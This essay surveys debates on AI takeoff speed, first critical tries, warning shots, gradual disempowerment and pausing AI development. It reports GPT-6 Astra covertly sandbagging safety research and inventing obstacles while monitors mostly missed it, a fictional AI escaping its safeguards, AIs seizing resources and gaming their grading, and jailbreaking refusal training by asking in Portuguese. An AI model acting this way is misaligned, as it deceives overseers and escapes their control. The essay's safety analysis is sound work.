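Yudkowsky and Soares have another argument that doesn't depend on a sharp turn. In *A Closer Look at Before and After*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they divide AI development into the time before AI could kill everyone and the time after. Developers can safely test their methods only on the earlier AIs, so the methods must work the first time developers use them on an AI that could kill everyone.

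Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to testing whether your co-worker Bob should be dictator of your country by making him mock dictator of your town. Bob knows the townspeople are watching and can still throw him out, so his good behaviour is weak evidence of what he would do with an army. Developers could try to convince a weak AI that it has a real chance to take over, but an AI that falls for the trick is less capable than the one they are worried about, and a pretend weapon is different from one the AI has built and understands.

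Yudkowsky's *Irretrievability* (2026) argues that gradual progress doesn't remove the problem. It gives the example of France in 1940, when German troops crossed the border one battalion after another, but France couldn't study the first battalion and rebuild its defences before the next arrived. Another example is the Mars Observer, a space probe that NASA launched in 1992. NASA knew the relevant physics and had learned from earlier missions, but it lost contact with the probe three days before it was due to enter orbit. Fuel vapour had probably leaked and built up during eleven months without gravity, conditions that tests on Earth could not fully reproduce.

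Christiano accepts that there will be a first critical try, but he argues that people can learn something about alignment before it by studying small versions of the failures they fear and improving their methods by trial and error. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, points out that the moon landing also had to work the first time, and did, because engineers had learned enough from similar problems with less at stake. He adds that even a sip from a new bottle of water is a critical try, because the bottle might contain a deadly poison, but the risk is too small to worry about.

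The disagreement is about how much people can learn from weaker AIs. Yudkowsky agrees that people can learn something, but thinks it won't be enough. Several commenters on his essay replied that whether it is enough is a question of quantity, and that examples from war and space travel can't settle it for AI.

Intermediate models solve only part of the problem. With ten models instead of two between today's AI and one that could take over, the last safe model will be closer in ability to the first dangerous one, but it still won't have a real opportunity to take over. But opportunities may also arrive gradually. One AI might have a 1% chance of success, a later one 10% and a still later one 50%. If some AIs try despite poor odds, people will see real attempts fail before one is likely to succeed. The first-try argument is therefore strongest if AIs wait until they are almost sure to win.

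Clara Collier criticised *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (IABIED) in *More Was Possible*, and in the discussion *Contra Collier on IABIED* she argued that the book's case depends on a radical discontinuity. In the book's story, an AI called Sable thinks for sixteen hours overnight, develops a way of reasoning that defeats its developers' safeguards, and plans its escape. Collier thinks there is a very wide range of ability in which AIs would outdo human experts but still couldn't take over. For example, designing new biological weapons might take many slow experiments, however clever the designer.

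A defender of the book answered that Sable's improvements are no stranger than the improvements between real generations of models. He also noted that safety training has often failed in simple ways. In late 2022, companies trained models in English to refuse requests for methamphetamine recipes, but in 2024 users could still get around the training by asking in Portuguese.

Collier accepts that the chance of disaster is unacceptably high, but rejects the book's claim that disaster is certain. That seems right. People have good reason to fear the first critical try even if progress is smooth, but near-certainty of failure would require either a jump or strong evidence that lessons from weaker AIs hardly carry over.

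### Which kind of AI comes first

Scott Alexander, at Astral Codex Ten, asks whether the least capable AI that could solve alignment will arrive before the first AI that could take over. An AI that solves alignment might not need to be smarter than the best human researchers, because a company could run millions of copies of it for centuries of subjective time. If the alignment-solving AI comes first, it could help people make the more dangerous AI safe.

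This is Alexander's main reason for giving only a 20% chance that the first AIs able to eliminate humanity will want to do so. If companies did only as much safety work as normal business incentives encourage, he would put the chance at 50%.

A fast takeoff doesn't necessarily ruin this plan. Christiano points out that AI able to speed up AI research should also be able to speed up alignment research. If both go ten times as fast, a company has a tenth of the time but can do the same amount of alignment work. Work that doesn't speed up, such as having people check the results, is still a problem.

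Suppose that at today's pace, dangerous AI is twelve months away and the necessary safety research also takes twelve months. AI can speed up nine-tenths of that research, but the other tenth, about five weeks, is human checks that it can't speed up.

| Speed-up from AI | Time until the dangerous AI | Time the safety research takes | Share finished in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 months | 12 months | 100% |
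| 2 times | 6 months | 6.6 months | 91% |
| 10 times | 1.2 months | 2.3 months | 53% |
| 50 times | 1 week | 6 weeks | 17% |

The company could finish on time by skipping the human checks, but it would then have to trust the AI's own account of whether the research had worked.

The dangerous AI might also come before AI that can help solve alignment, because alignment is partly a philosophical problem and companies find it easier to train AI on tasks with clear answers. Alexander replies that companies already train AI to do machine-learning research, which should help with alignment too, and that some safety research has fairly objective measures of success. If the dangerous AI still comes first, slower progress won't change the order, but it will give human researchers more time to solve alignment themselves.

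A misaligned AI might also do bad safety research on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. According to Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, a company that suspects sandbagging loses much of the benefit of its best research tools, but if it wrongly trusts them, they can sabotage its work without anyone noticing.

Alexander thinks sandbagging would be harder than it sounds. A misaligned AI would want its successor to share its goals, so it too would need to solve the alignment problem. It would have to do good research in secret while giving people a convincing fake version, and better monitoring might catch it. Developers could also offer one AI a reward for exposing another. But an AI that cared only about its current task wouldn't care about its successor's goals, so it could sandbag without doing secret research.

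### AI as a safety researcher in 2026

AI is already good at safety research that produces a clear score. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* describes an experiment in which nine AI agents looked for a way to make a model trained without correct labels perform as well as one trained with them. After 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000, they had closed 97% of the performance gap.

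In August 2026, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner) tested whether AI agents could reduce ten measurable failures, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and jailbreaks (prompts that get around safety training). The agents proposed training methods and data that reduced all ten without making the models less capable.

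According to Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, AI agents closed 85% of the gap between the original model's deception score and a perfect score, while human researchers closed 20%. The agents' methods also worked on tests the agents had not seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. The agents reached these results through repeated testing, which may explain part of their lead.

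This is good evidence that AI can fix failures people already know how to measure, but much weaker evidence about an AI with hidden goals, which could behave well during the tests.

AI does much worse at judging which safety research is worth doing. Baig, Joren and Benton (August 2026), in "TASTE", asked models to choose the better of two research proposals. Over 92 pairs, the best model agreed with experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. Guessing on 92 pairs would usually score between 40% and 60%, so the best model may have been little better than chance. Sarah Wang (November 2026), in "GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...", found that two newer models scored near chance and a third scored below it.

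"Covert underperformance on safety research tasks" (OpenAI, November 2026) reported something close to sandbagging. OpenAI staff had seen GPT-6 Astra abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. OpenAI then gave the model matching coding tasks, described as either safety research or research to make AI more capable. The model completed about 10% of the graded items in the safety version and about 16% in the other.

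The drop coincided with ethical doubts about the work, and OpenAI thinks the model could reasonably have openly refused many of the tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitoring. So this is not evidence that GPT-6 Astra was planning a takeover. But OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behaviour. Without the matching tasks, a company that saw a score of 10% might conclude only that safety research is hard.

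The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had shown essentially no gap, so a test on that model would not have predicted the problem. This is a small, harmless version of the failure that Yudkowsky and Soares fear. It also weakens an argument Christiano made in reply, that training would weed out AIs that hide their abilities because companies constantly reward impressive work. Here the gap grew during reinforcement learning. The example does support his broader view that people can find such failures early and study them, though OpenAI has not yet found the exact cause.

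### The point of no return and warning shots

Alexander defines the point of no return as the point after which humans would have no plausible chance of stopping an AI that wanted to eliminate them. It could come years before any attack if AI ran so much of the economy and government that people could no longer agree to change course. The AI would also need a plan for keeping its power stations and data centres running without people.

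He gives a 25% chance that this point will come less than three years after an AI can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, a 50% chance that it will take less than ten years and a 75% chance that it will take less than fifty. He reached these figures by roughly combining his other guesses. The point might come sooner if AI becomes extremely good at persuasion, since it could then talk people out of stopping it even if it was not yet widely used or superhuman at everything else.

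Alexander uses "warning shot" to mean a disaster or near-disaster that makes people as frightened of AI as they were of terrorism after 11 September 2001 or of COVID in March 2020. He gives a 50% chance that one will happen before the point of no return. An AI capable of planning something terrible might foolishly attempt it too early. Even a rational AI might gamble at poor odds if it expects its developers to replace it soon.

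On the other hand, people will probably be slow to let an erratic AI control anything dangerous. By the time they trust one with important systems, it may be clever enough to wait until a takeover could succeed. People may also dismiss smaller accidents as ordinary bugs. If a self-driving car crashes, most people will blame faulty software, whatever the AI was trying to do.

Jumps make a warning shot less likely, because fewer generations of models will be capable of serious harm but not of takeover. Suppose each such generation has a 20% chance of causing a warning shot. The chance of at least one is then 67% with five generations, compared with 20% with a single generation.

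But slow progress doesn't guarantee a warning either. In *What failure looks like* (2019), Christiano suggests that if companies are good at fixing small failures, there may be no medium-sized ones before a catastrophe. Fixing the small failures might make people more confident in AI, even if the same fixes would not stop a more capable model.

A warning is also useful only if people respond well. In *Will there be warning shots?*, Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that a shock would suddenly make governments competent, citing the poor response to COVID. They still want people to prepare now to make use of any warning that comes. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* tries to identify what would make a warning successful, and notes that current AI causes far less harm than its authors fear from superintelligence. That difference gives people an easy reason to wait for more evidence.

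### Institutions that work at human speed

Even a clear warning would be of limited use if the next stage arrived before anyone could act on it. MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate this by imagining the last hundred years of technological progress compressed into ten. The Manhattan Project would start three months before the bombing of Hiroshima. The Cuban Missile Crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have twenty minutes to decide how to respond to the Soviet ultimatum.

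The danger comes from the things that don't speed up, including human thought and negotiation and the fixed timetables of many institutions. If everything sped up equally, history would be the same but faster. Instead, relative to the pace of technology, it would be as if people were awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

AI advisers could help, but officials would still have to understand the advice, decide whether to trust it and persuade others. Legislatures can pass laws that take effect automatically when an AI reaches some threshold. This would save time in an emergency, but they would have to choose a good threshold before they know what the emergency will look like.

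Governments may respond too late even if AI improves smoothly. For example, a law that takes two years to pass may come too late if AI moves through several stages in that time. A jump makes this worse mainly by removing the evidence that could have persuaded the government to start early.

### Losing control without a jump

Christiano's 2019 essay describes two ways in which people could lose control while AI improves gradually. In one, AI makes society extremely good at achieving whatever is easy to measure. Police forces reduce reported crime by hiding crimes and discouraging complaints. Companies raise profits by manipulating their customers, and advisers give investors the false impression that their investments are doing good. For a time, people notice these problems and improve the measures, but eventually the system becomes too complicated for them to correct.

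There may never be a moment when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong. People get richer for a while, and the early problems look like familiar ones, such as corporate lobbying. A country that slows down AI may quickly fall behind its rivals, which makes it harder for any country to stop.

In Christiano's other scenario, training produces AIs that seek influence. At first they are useful and harmless, because that is the best way to get more responsibility. Then a war, natural disaster or serious cyberattack causes some of them to fail or start seizing resources. That makes the situation worse and gives other AIs a reason to do the same. If people depend too heavily on AI by then, they can't recover. The final loss of control is sudden, although the AIs' abilities may have improved smoothly for years.

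*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a route to takeover in which AIs need not seek power. Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people. Companies need workers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI does this work better and more cheaply, those institutions have less reason to care what people want. A government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies, for example, has less to fear from a general strike. People might keep their right to vote while it matters less every year.

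This is a reasonable concern, but losing bargaining power doesn't automatically lead to bad treatment. Many countries look after retired people, partly because they can vote and partly because others care about them. It is unclear whether laws and sympathy would be enough if nearly everyone were in that position and AI also shaped the news, the economy and political decisions.

A slow transition between stages makes it less likely that a single AI will get a decisive strategic advantage. Carlsmith uses four kinds of takeover to consider what else could go wrong.

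| Who could take power | How hard it is to prevent AIs from getting this ability |
|---|---|
| One AI acting alone | People may be able to prevent it by keeping the rest of the world strong enough |
| Several AIs that coordinate | Harder, because people may rely on some of these AIs to restrain the others |
| Many AIs acting within a short period, without coordinating | Harder still, because blocking communication between them is not enough |
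| Many AIs acting over a long period, without coordinating | Easier than over a short period, because people have time to notice and correct each case |

Slower progress also gives AI more time to spread through companies, governments and armies before it is capable enough to be dangerous. Christiano's scenarios depend on this wide use, which becomes less likely as takeoff gets faster. He thinks that in a very fast takeoff, similar problems would arise inside an AI company instead of across the world. Slower progress gives people more time to correct mistakes, but more of society may depend on AI by the time a mistake becomes serious.

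### Whether to slow down

Christiano, the best-known defender of gradual takeoff, told an audience in Toronto in November 2026 that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", according to Forbes Australia's "'Sock puppets': the Hinton Lectures ring a three-year alarm bell...". His concern is still that training rewards models for getting high scores instead of helping people, and that the models are learning to game the grading.

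A commenter in *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* reports that Christiano now gives only a 40% chance of a slow takeoff by his own definition. This report is second-hand. His definition also depends on economic growth, so the estimate doesn't necessarily mean that he expects a jump in ability.

METR was less alarmed about the models of July 2026. In "Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report" (October 2026), its best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models low. It attributed the low risk mainly to the models not being capable enough to do such harm, and less to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the same methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic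 withheld from the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than public evidence suggested.

If a model is safe only because its abilities are limited, that safety lasts only until the next important stage. METR published its review more than three months after the start of July. At the growth rate it measured in November, the best models could by then handle tasks almost twice as long as at the start of July. In AI 2027, going from a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) to a superintelligent one takes about four months, so a review published after a similar delay could be out of date by a whole stage.

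The AI Futures Project concludes that companies should stop or greatly slow developing the most advanced AI. Lifland and colleagues would prefer an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. They think companies are not on track to align a SAR, and that using a misaligned one to build its successors would put people in an extremely bad position. They also think China could probably steal the method for training a SAR, and perhaps the model itself.

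The case for slowing down depends on how the agreement is designed, but not on a jump, because time to test each model is also useful if progress is smooth. Alexander suggests that the United States and China monitor each other's data centres and limit training to a rate that lets researchers test every generation of models thoroughly. He thinks this could gain 20 to 50 years. He gives a 40% chance that the two countries will agree to a well-designed pause before the point of no return, but only a 15% chance that the United States would succeed if it tried to negotiate one immediately.

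A badly designed pause could create a jump. If companies stopped training but kept buying chips and improving their algorithms, the first model after the pause might be far more capable than the last one before it. Alexander also worries that a pause could give the lead to countries that don't take part. During a long pause, people might destroy themselves by other means before AI could help. For a thirty-year pause, he estimates a 5% chance each of destruction by biological weapons, nuclear weapons and social decline, but he still thinks the pause would probably be worthwhile.

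Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan put more emphasis on reforming institutions and on societal resilience, which they call the most neglected defence against AI risks. They expect people and organisations to set the pace of AI's effects, which would leave time for this work. Resilience could also help if they are wrong about the pace, as long as people build it early. Better computer security, for example, makes an attack harder whether the AI behind it arrived gradually or suddenly. Security is less useful against gradual disempowerment, because it doesn't give companies or governments a reason to keep depending on people.
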